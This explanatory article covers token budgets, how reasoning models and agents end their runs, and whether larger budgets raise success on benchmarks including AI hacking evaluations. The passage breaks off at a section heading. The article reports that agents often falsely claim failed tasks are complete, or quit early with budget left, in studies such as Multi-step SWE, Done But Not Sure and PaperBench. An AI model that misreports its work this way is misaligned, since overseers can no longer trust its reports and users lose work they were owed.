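# Token budgets and persistence: when AI models give up on hard problems, and whether more tokens change it

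## Token budgets and the ways a run can end

Large language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called its "thinking", before it answers. A reasoning model that can use tools, such as a command line or a Python interpreter, and act over many steps is called an agent. Every token costs money and takes time, so operators nearly always set a token budget, the most tokens that one attempt at a problem may use.

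A run is one attempt at a problem, from the prompt until the model stops or something stops it. The token budget hardly matters on easy problems, but a run on a hard problem can fail because it reaches the budget or because the model ends it before using all its tokens. A success rate alone doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, although a larger budget can directly help only the runs that reached the old limit.

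### What the extra tokens do

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a reasoning model as a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action based on everything written so far. An action may be a single token, a tool call, a proof step or a code edit. On a hard problem, the model tends to work in a loop. It tries an approach, checks an intermediate result, finds something wrong, and goes back to try another approach, sometimes using a tool for a calculation.

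Researchers who study these traces label the steps. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reproduces a common list from Gandhi and colleagues: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and chaining backward from the goal. The classifier prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts only the check itself as verification. If the check fails and the model switches to another approach, the switch counts as backtracking. The annotation rules in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also separate new proposals from deductions, partly by wording ("Alternatively" marks a proposal, "Thus" a deduction).

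A longer run is not necessarily better, since a model can use 50,000 tokens re-deriving the same wrong equation. Persistence here means continuing to search productively after a failed attempt, and token counts alone are not enough to establish that.

### How a model stops

A reasoning model stops thinking and writes its answer once it produces a token that marks the end of the thinking. No separate component decides when this happens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the end marker, and the software draws one. Stopping is therefore partly chance, so the same model will stop at different lengths on different tries at the same problem.

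Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured how late the closing marker comes. They gave competition mathematics problems to small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and located the step at which the right answer first appeared. In more than half of the correct responses, the model kept writing after that step. In one example it had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. They then changed the sampling procedure to keep several candidate continuations and favour those to which the model assigned a high probability as a whole. On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, while its average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. In these continuations, the closing marker ranked at the top of the candidates when it appeared.

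Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling obscures this. That seems a fair reading for problems the model can solve, but it is much less clear what the finding implies for problems where the model has not yet produced a right answer. Some of the surplus tokens also go to checking, which is reasonable when the model has no answer key.

Agents also run inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes back results and decides when a run ends. A harness usually ends the run when the model calls a "submit" tool or sends a message that calls no tool, but it can let the run continue. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the harness replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other it gave oracle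 feedback, truthfully telling the model whether the answer was correct. Unless the answer ended the run, the harness then prompted the model to refine it or try something substantially different. A run ended when the model submitted a correct answer (with oracle feedback only), when the budget ran out, or when a second model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. A model therefore could not end a run just by choosing to stop, and the closest it could come was to keep submitting equivalent answers.

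### What training rewards

When a model stops depends largely on its training. Developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a verifier program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the update makes the tokens of successful runs more likely, including the closing marker. Because the mark depends only on the answer, persistence is rewarded only when it leads to a solution. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) notes that such training still produces unnecessarily long thinking.

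Part of the reason is how the training algorithm calculates penalties. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares each run's score with the average of its group and, in its original form, divides the result by the run's length. A longer wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token. If two wrong runs each have a penalty of −1 before the division, the penalty per token is 0.0005 for a run of 2,000 tokens and 0.00005 for a run of 20,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traced longer outputs to this bias, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

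*Concise Reasoning* also covers problems that the model never solves in training, the case that matters most for giving up. If every run in the group scores zero, no run beats the average and the reward provides no training signal. In the experiment on unsolvable problems, only the penalty for drifting from a reference model still influenced training, and under it the shortest responses became much shorter.

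Developers train models to keep their thinking short, and how they do it probably matters a good deal for hard problems. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes two early methods. Kimi k1.5's developers penalised the longer responses within each group. ThinkPrune cut responses off at a maximum length, which usually left no answer to mark and so no reward, and then lowered the maximum in stages. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) includes a length reward that gives shorter responses a bonus only if they are correct, while wrong ones earn no bonus at any length. A cut-off denies a model credit for any search that would have succeeded beyond it, whereas a bonus limited to correct answers puts no pressure on the length of failed attempts. The leading laboratories publish little about how they combine these methods, so tracing when a particular frontier model gives up to its training is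 mostly guesswork.

### Which tokens, and which limit

Some token budgets count only output tokens (what the model writes, including its thinking), while others count total tokens (everything it reads and writes), so two budgets with the same number can differ by a factor of a hundred. The difference is small for a single question and answer but very large for an agent, because the model rereads the history at every call. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each with an average of 80,000 tokens of history, and writes 1,000 new tokens each time. It uses 100,000 output tokens but 8.1 million total tokens. (Cached history costs less to reread, but it still counts toward the total.) Even specialists use the units inconsistently. McFadyen and colleagues give the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as 64,000 output tokens in one passage and 64,000 total tokens in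 another.

A limit on one model call also differs from a limit on the whole run. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, a run could use 5 to 30 million total tokens, but no single call could use more than 16,000 for reasoning. A model in that setting has to spread a long search over many calls and carry its findings from one to the next.

The history an agent carries forward is limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Context compaction gets around this limit. When the history in these experiments passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary the model had written, and the run continued. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, so it may well retry a failed approach that the summary doesn't mention.

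Providers also offer effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Raising the setting increases typical token use but doesn't guarantee any particular amount, and it doesn't reliably improve success rates. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) had agents recover hidden strings from compiled programs. On a matched set of harder challenges, Claude Opus solved 51.7% at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high. OpenAI's Codex model rose from 24.1% at its baseline to 34.5% at its highest setting, but did worse than the baseline at medium. These runs had a dollar cap, so heavier reasoning may have left less money for further steps.

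An operator can limit a run by dollars, hours or number of turns as well as by tokens. The operator may hide the limit from the model (a hidden cap) or state it, sometimes with a running count (an announced budget). Only a model that knows its budget can pace itself to fit it.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

At any token budget, a run has finished with a right answer, finished with a wrong one, or not finished. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats right and wrong completion as competing risks, a framework from medical statistics for cases where a patient may die of one cause before another could kill them.

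Their example problem is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. They show three responses by one small model, Qwen3-8B, under a hidden cap of 4,096 output tokens. The first narrows down which primes are possible, checks them and returns 97 after 1,478 tokens. The second starts with the same idea but makes a mistake in one division, getting a remainder of 13 instead of 33. It therefore rejects 97 and finishes at 3,032 tokens with 353, which is not a factor. The third tests small primes one at a time and is working on 43 when the cap cuts it off. That method would have reached 97 if carried through correctly. Nobody can know whether this run would have got there, and the framework leaves its eventual outcome open instead of counting it as a wrong answer.

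The central quantity is the hazard: the chance that an event happens in the next stretch of tokens, given that it has not happened yet. Write h₁(t) for the hazard of finishing right after t tokens and h₂(t) for that of finishing wrong. The chance that a run is still going at t is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t [h_1(u) + h_2(u)]\,du\right)$$

and the chance that it has finished with a right answer by t is

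$$F_1(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du.$$

The chance of a wrong finish, F₂, has the same form with h₂ in place of h₁, and F₁ + F₂ + S = 1 at every budget. The integral for F₁ contains S because a run can only solve the problem at token t if it is still running at token t. Anything that ends runs early therefore lowers the success rate, even if the model's ability to solve the problem is unchanged.

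Jiang and colleagues fitted the framework to 278,700 responses by ten open-model configurations on competition mathematics. The split between wrong and unfinished responses varied widely across configurations. On the 1,387 questions held back for evaluation, with ten runs each, Qwen2.5-14B gave 3,041 wrong answers and hit the token cap 23 times, while Qwen3.5-9B gave 285 wrong answers and hit the cap 1,350 times. A higher cap could have rescued at most 23 of Qwen2.5-14B's 3,064 failures, but up to 1,350 of Qwen3.5-9B's 1,635. Jiang and colleagues had switched off the models' long thinking mode and set a cap that was very small by current standards, so the numbers do not carry over to frontier agents, but the distinction between wrong and unfinished responses does.

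*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates unfinished runs, which hit the length limit, by whether they had already stated an answer, possibly the correct one, before being cut off.

### Solving against quitting

A simpler version of the framework, with hazards that never change, makes the trade-off easy to see. The illustration that follows is the author's own, with rates picked for convenient arithmetic and not measured on any model. Let s be the rate at which a run solves its problem and q the rate at which it quits, in any of the ways that a model can quit. The chance of success by budget B is then

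$$\frac{s}{s+q}\left(1 - e^{-(s+q)B}\right).$$

Take s = 0.2 per million tokens and vary q.

| Quitting rate q (per million tokens) | Solved by 1M tokens | Solved by 5M | Still running at 5M | Ceiling with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.6% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 15.0% | 31.7% | 5.0% | 33% |
| 0 | 18.1% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 100% |

With q = 0.8, a fivefold increase in the budget raises the success rate by about seven percentage points, and no budget raises it above 20%. The curve of success against tokens flattens because nearly all the unsuccessful runs have quit, not because the model has reached the limit of its ability. Cutting q to 0.4 raises the ceiling to 33%, but only if the extra search is as productive as the earlier search. If the runs that would have quit continue without making progress, the ceiling stays at 20% and the cost rises.

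When hazards are constant, quitting early doesn't increase the average number of tokens needed per solution, as long as someone restarts the model. With q = 0.8 and no limit, the average run lasts 1 million tokens and one in five succeeds. With q = 0.4, the average run lasts 1.67 million tokens and one in three succeeds. Both work out to 5 million tokens per solution. Longer runs need fewer tokens per solution than restarts only if the solving rate rises as work accumulates, and they need more if it falls.

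In the fits by Jiang and colleagues, the hazard of a right answer rises early in a run and then declines for every configuration. Part of that decline may be a selection effect, since easier problems finish first and leave the harder ones behind, though the statistical model adjusts for features of the question. Forcing the hazards to be constant raised the average error in predicted pass@k (the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds) from about 0.9 percentage points to 6.4.

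There are three views of why models fail on hard problems. The first is that the budget is too small, and the harness cuts off many runs while the model is still searching productively. The UK AI Security Institute's capability curves, which plot success against tokens used, are supposed to show this. The second is that models quit too soon, while the solving rate is still well above zero, so they wouldn't use a larger budget. The third is that models carry on too long, well after the solving rate has fallen to almost zero.

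### The forms of giving up

A model gives up when it ends its search without a correct answer while budget remains. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, whether or not the model admits it. Models usually don't admit it.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the best breakdown of how runs end. It tested nine frontier models on 69 long programming tasks, divided into 574 steps with two to four hours allowed for each, and labelled a sample of the agents' final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it listed specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Only 3% of reports cited the time budget, and 19% of failed steps ended with no report. A report that names no shortcoming is also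 weak evidence of success, because 57% of steps with such reports failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

Agents can report success without having made any progress on the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) covers ten models that control embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. Depending on the model, the agent had made no progress at all in 65% to 88% of false reports of success. Agents also stop partway through a task and wait for further instructions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a whole research project to carry out. It wrote up a hypothesis, announced "Stopping" and said it was ready for the next instruction after four turns and about 65 seconds, without having run an experiment.

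A model may also repeat an old answer until the harness intervenes, submit a guess, or state that it cannot solve the problem. Guesses are hard to count because an observer cannot tell them from honest mistakes.

How often failed runs reach their limit depends heavily on the study.

| Study | Limit | Failed runs that reached it | How the others mostly ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 2 to 4 hours per step | 12% (to within five minutes) | stopped early, most often reporting success |
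| McFadyen and colleagues, terminal tasks with oracle feedback | 10M total tokens | 39% | repeated an earlier answer |
| *DevicesWorld* (2026), tasks across several devices | number of interactions | 42% | declared the task complete |
| Benkraouda and colleagues | $3 or 30 rounds of planning | 69% | gave up |

Some of the spread comes from differences in how generous the limits were, but models also differ a lot under the same limit. In the runs by Benkraouda and colleagues, Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet reached the cost limit in 95% of its failures, so an average of the two would not represent either model.

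Agents also make the reverse error, which *Diagnosing with Insights* calls a termination miss, when they keep acting after producing their final answer. In *Done, But Not Sure*, one model exhausted its budget without ever reporting in 66% of episodes. In some episodes of this kind, the agent had already reached the goal. A log would show these as "budget exhausted", but more budget would not have helped.

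Early stopping also makes it hard to tell whether a larger budget would help. Zeng and colleagues decline to say whether more time would have raised their agents' success rates, because the agents that failed seldom used all the time they had.

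## The case that the budget is the main limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes the fullest case that token budgets hold models back. Testers usually give an agent a modest budget and count any run that uses it up as a failure, even if the agent was still making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) therefore treats a score at one budget as a lower bound on capability while scores are still rising with budget, and recommends that evaluators report the whole curve of scores against budget.

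Small budgets used to make little difference because earlier agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) described a change in models released around November 2025. AISI raised its limit on hacking tasks to 50 million total tokens, and the AI security company Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns. The newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained much less. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

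### Caps on competition mathematics

The effect is easiest to see on problems that a model answers in a single response. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a way of training models to think more briefly, but it also tests six existing models under a series of caps on output tokens. The test problems included 30 from AIME, a hard competition for school students, and a broader, easier set called MATH.

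| Model and test | 32K cap | 16K | 8K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, AIME | 93.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MATH | 98.6% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AIME | 83.3% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MATH | 97.8% | 90.4% | 72.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, AIME | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, MATH | 96.2% | 80.4% | 64.8% | 43.2% |

Tight caps hurt the harder problems most. When the cap dropped from 32K to 8K tokens, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy fell 73 points on AIME and 25 on MATH. Its AIME responses under the 8K cap averaged 7,988 tokens, so nearly all of them must have run into the limit. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 8,332 tokens on AIME under both the 16K and 32K caps, with the same accuracy, because its runs were already finishing on their own at 16K.

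In the main comparison by Zeng, Hua and colleagues, where outside models were capped at about 2,000 output tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.3% of AIME. Anyone who saw only that score would badly underestimate the model. Few people would set such a low cap for a hard problem in 2026, though, so the open question is whether token limits also hold back agents with budgets in the millions.

### Seven benchmarks under large budgets

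McFadyen and colleagues, all affiliated with AISI, ran the broadest test of this. Their main experiment covered six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, 86 tasks on a command line, with a cap of 10 million total tokens
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 changes to real software projects, 30 million
- FrontierMath, 12 expert-level mathematics problems, 10 million
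- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 questions answered without tools, 5 million
- HealthBench, 100 hard medical questions marked against doctors' rubrics, 10 million

They added data that AISI had already collected on two hacking tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden string, with a cap of 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a cap of 100 million tokens. This brought the total to twelve models, though no benchmark covers all of them. Each model made five runs per task in each feedback condition, and the hacking tests had only oracle feedback. The harness compacted long histories and repeatedly prompted the model for new submissions.

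To draw a capability curve, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the token count κ at which each run first submitted a correct answer. The height of the curve at budget t is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where s is 1 if the run ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it never does. (HealthBench uses the run's best score instead, and The Last Ones counts steps completed.)

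A curve defined this way cannot fall, because a model that submits the right answer at 1 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 3 million still gets full credit. That makes sense for capture-the-flag tasks, where a submitted string either works or doesn't, but it is generous for a medical question, where the user has no way to pick out the best of several answers. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or only the last submission. Success rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

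Every point on a curve also comes from the same long runs, since nobody reran the models at each smaller budget. This hardly matters if the model isn't told about the cap. But a model that is told it has a small budget might do better than the curve shows, and the curve would then overstate what the larger budget adds.

### How much the larger budgets gained

McFadyen and colleagues measured the gains by comparing success at the highest budget in common use with success at their own cap. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

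| Benchmark | Usual limit and tested cap (total tokens) | Gain in points, with spread among models | Gain per tenfold increase | Failures at the usual limit that later succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K to 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 | 17% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | 1% |
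| HealthBench | 16K to 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | not applicable |

The final column is the most direct check on the claim that many recorded failures are runs cut off too early. On FrontierMath, about 51% of runs had succeeded by 1 million tokens and 62.5% by 10 million, so roughly a quarter of the runs that failed at the lower limit needed more tokens. That is a substantial share, but even here the other three quarters still failed with ten times the budget. On the two software benchmarks, nearly all the successes came within the usual limits.

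The raw gains are hard to compare because the budgets rose by very different factors. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, though this estimate is rough because it rests on a short stretch of the curve. TerminalBench's baseline of 7.3 million tokens is also high. Official runs have time limits, with a median of 15 minutes per task, and the 7.3 million figure is converted from the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The low end of the usual range is closer to 1 million. AISI measured from there and reported a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two figures can both be right because they start from different budgets.

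The FrontierMath result needs the most caution. It covers only twelve problems, so a model that goes from never solving one to always solving it gains 8.3 points. The average gain was 11.7 points, or about one and a half problems, with a spread of 11 points, so some models gained far less than the average. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the rest. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

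On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget mostly lets the model submit more answers. Reasoning was limited to 16,000 tokens per call, so a run that passed 64,000 would usually have submitted an answer already, and any later correct answer earned full credit. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on which answers were wrong and 8.3 when it didn't. Both gains are weak evidence that the budget had been cutting off one long train of thought.

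McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves were still rising at the cap. They took the gain over the last doubling and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

They called a curve flat if a tenfold increase in tokens added less than 1 percentage point. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within its usual 16,000 tokens. The threshold is low, since a curve counts as still improving even if going from 10 million tokens to 100 million would add barely more than a point.

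For most published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the budget mattered. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including papers, leaderboards and developers' reports, and 42 gave no token budget. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, sensibly suggests that a single score is fine if performance barely changes with spending, but that a measure that accounts for spending is needed if it changes a lot.

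### Reach, reliability and efficiency

An average success rate can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it solves the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separate these, and measure cost as well:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model unlocks, meaning that it solves them in at least two runs.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks the model has unlocked.
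- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve an unlocked task.

They fitted each measure against the model's release date and the task's difficulty. The table shows the estimated change in each measure, for a task of average difficulty, from the oldest model to the newest, which was released roughly a year later.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
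|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Newer models improved in reach on every benchmark and in reliability on all but HealthBench. Both gains were larger on the harder tasks in FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. Efficiency gains were less consistent. They are also harder to measure, because newer models unlock harder tasks, which may take more tokens and hide any savings. When McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model had unlocked, the token savings remained on the four benchmarks where they had appeared.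 FrontierMath had only four tasks that every model had unlocked, too few to analyse.

AISI concludes that newer models get more out of large budgets, so a fixed budget understates their ability by a growing margin. The table alone doesn't show this, because it gives performance with the full budget. A better test is the slope of each model's capability curve between the point where the model starts to solve tasks and the point where the curve flattens. The slopes were clearly steeper for newer models on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, but showed little or no trend on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget grew over time. AISI also notes that newer models do worse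 than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI has an explanation for why curves keep rising: longer tasks simply take more tokens. It gathered 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each one, it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the token count with the time a skilled human would need. The relationship is roughly a power law,

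$$T \propto h^{\alpha},$$

where T is the number of tokens, h is the human time and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long costs an agent ten times as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it costs five times as many.

A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. Using the run that took the fewest tokens strengthens the argument, because it removes much of the waste in a typical run. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons a model can use more tokens. The task may be bigger, or the model may use more tokens relative to the cost of having a human do the task. If α is close to 1, tokens per hour of human work stay about constant, and most of the extra tokens used on long tasks are due to the size of the tasks. A tester who gives a 10-hour task the same budget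 as a 10-minute one is then allowing a sixtieth as many tokens per hour of human work.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute-long task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week-long one, which grow faster than the exponent in its formula allows. If α is 1 and a minute-long task takes 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task should take 300,000 rather than millions. The figures would fit better if the exponent described human time as a function of tokens. Inverting 0.7 would then give an exponent of about 1.4, and the hour-long task would take 1.7 million tokens. AISI had not published the underlying analysis when the article appeared, so the exponent is best treated as approximate.

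The data also leave out tasks that no model solved, since these have no successful run from which to take a minimum token count. Among long tasks, only those that can be solved within the token cap can appear, which would tend to make the fitted line too shallow.

The power law may also explain why the average success rate rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the budget. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), looked at individual tasks. For any one task, the successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on that task stays near zero, climbs over a fairly narrow range of budgets and then levels off. A simple way to write the average over N tasks is

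$$F(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log B - m_j}{w_j}\right),$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1, m marks the budget at which success on the task takes off, w sets how gradual the climb is, and p is the success rate the model eventually reaches. Suppose that 10 tasks in every 100 take off between 1 million and 10 million tokens and another 10 between 10 million and 100 million, and that the model eventually solves them every time. Each tenfold increase then adds about 10 points, even though no single task improves smoothly across the whole range.

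This picture supports the budget view, but it also limits what we can conclude from a run that hit the cap. The model may start to succeed at the task just past the cap, or p may be zero and no budget will help. A smooth average curve looks the same in both cases until someone does longer runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. Shorter runs still give some information, since 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart, whereas the full test takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens.

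### Time horizons at different budgets

Budgets also affect time horizons, the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Using a rate of 80%, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

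When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate for the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months, AISI's earlier estimate at the small budget, to about 3 months, though AISI fitted the two trends over different periods.

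The direction of the effect is easy to believe, but the 14-hour estimate is shaky. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so the estimate lies beyond anything the models attempted. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI also reports that without the 2.5 million token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later 14-hour figure comes from a statistical fit with a penalty term, and it probably depends a good deal on that penalty because the models failed so few long tasks. It would be safer to conclude that the horizon is longer than this suite can measure.

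Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six long tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, which makes that task a clear example of a budget-limited failure. The other results show how quickly the number of tokens a task needs can fall, since they used at most about 310,000 tokens per hour of human work. The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour. A tester who sets budgets by the power law should expect errors as large as the difference between those rates.

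### Where extra tokens stop helping

AISI finds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and suggests that they do little when feedback is weak or missing. The HealthBench results fit this account, since a model without tools or a marking scheme can keep rewriting a medical answer but gets no feedback on whether it has improved. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and list other possible reasons for the flat curves: the model may lack the medical knowledge, the harness may not suit the task, or the automated marker may not score better answers higher.

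SWE-Bench Pro fits the explanation less well, because its agents can run code and still gain almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens. Being able to check work seems to help, but a project's visible tests may miss errors that the hidden tests catch, and after 16 million tokens the model may have run out of things to try. AISI acknowledged early on that METR's results suggested steady gains might not extend to all software tasks.

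*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that higher token use in coding agents does not go with higher success, which appears to contradict the budget view. But it compares runs whose length the agents determined, so it doesn't show what happens when a tester raises the limit. Hard problems and runs that go wrong both use many tokens, so long runs can fail more often even if cutting them short would make things worse.

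The cost figures are a more serious objection. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000 per model. AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). On difficult tasks, it fell at first as the budget grew, then rose as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. The success rate can keep rising past that point, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may keep paying after a customer would sensibly stop.

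Making up for a weaker model with a larger token budget also takes a lot of compute. MIRI estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute to run the model. It also found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined.

The budget view explains the successes that come when a model is allowed to run past the usual token limit. It explains much less about the failures that remain. It has the most trouble with attempts that fail without reaching the cap, which made up most of the failures in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues.

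### Models released since April 2026

Newer models benefit from larger budgets than earlier ones did, at least in hacking. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) covers seven models released up to February 2026 and reports gains of up to 59% on its simulated attacks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI expects that recent models would improve further beyond 100 million tokens. In the curves drawn by McFadyen and colleagues, however, Mythos Preview's average progress on this test had already levelled off at a high but incomplete score. AISI reports higher scores at budgets above 100 million on its capture-the-flag tasks, and points to a model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode,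 a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch.

Outside hacking, recent results still improve with larger budgets, but the gains tend to shrink as budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates each agent's solutions at different budgets on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Every system improved with a larger budget on all four benchmarks. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at small budgets, but the gain per tenfold increase peaked and then declined.

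*OpenRUA* (2026), in which coding agents operate robots, plots success against output tokens for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These curves, too, are based on the point at which recorded runs first succeeded, not on separate runs at each budget. Raising Astra's effort setting increased its median output from 90 to 122 tokens per turn but lowered the average cost of an attempt from $11.8 to $10.0. Because output accounts for only part of the cost, thinking longer at each step can make the whole attempt cheaper.

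## The case that models quit too soon

On the second view, the failures that matter most are the runs that end with budget left. In the simple model of solving versus quitting, this means the quitting rate q is too high, and lowering it would raise the success rate even if the AI gained no new skill.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reported that earlier models also quit too soon. It tested six models on replicating 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours per paper. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming either that it had replicated the whole paper or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Those five models averaged between 3% and 13% of the available marks, so their claims of full replication can rarely have been true.

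### Evidence from AutoLab

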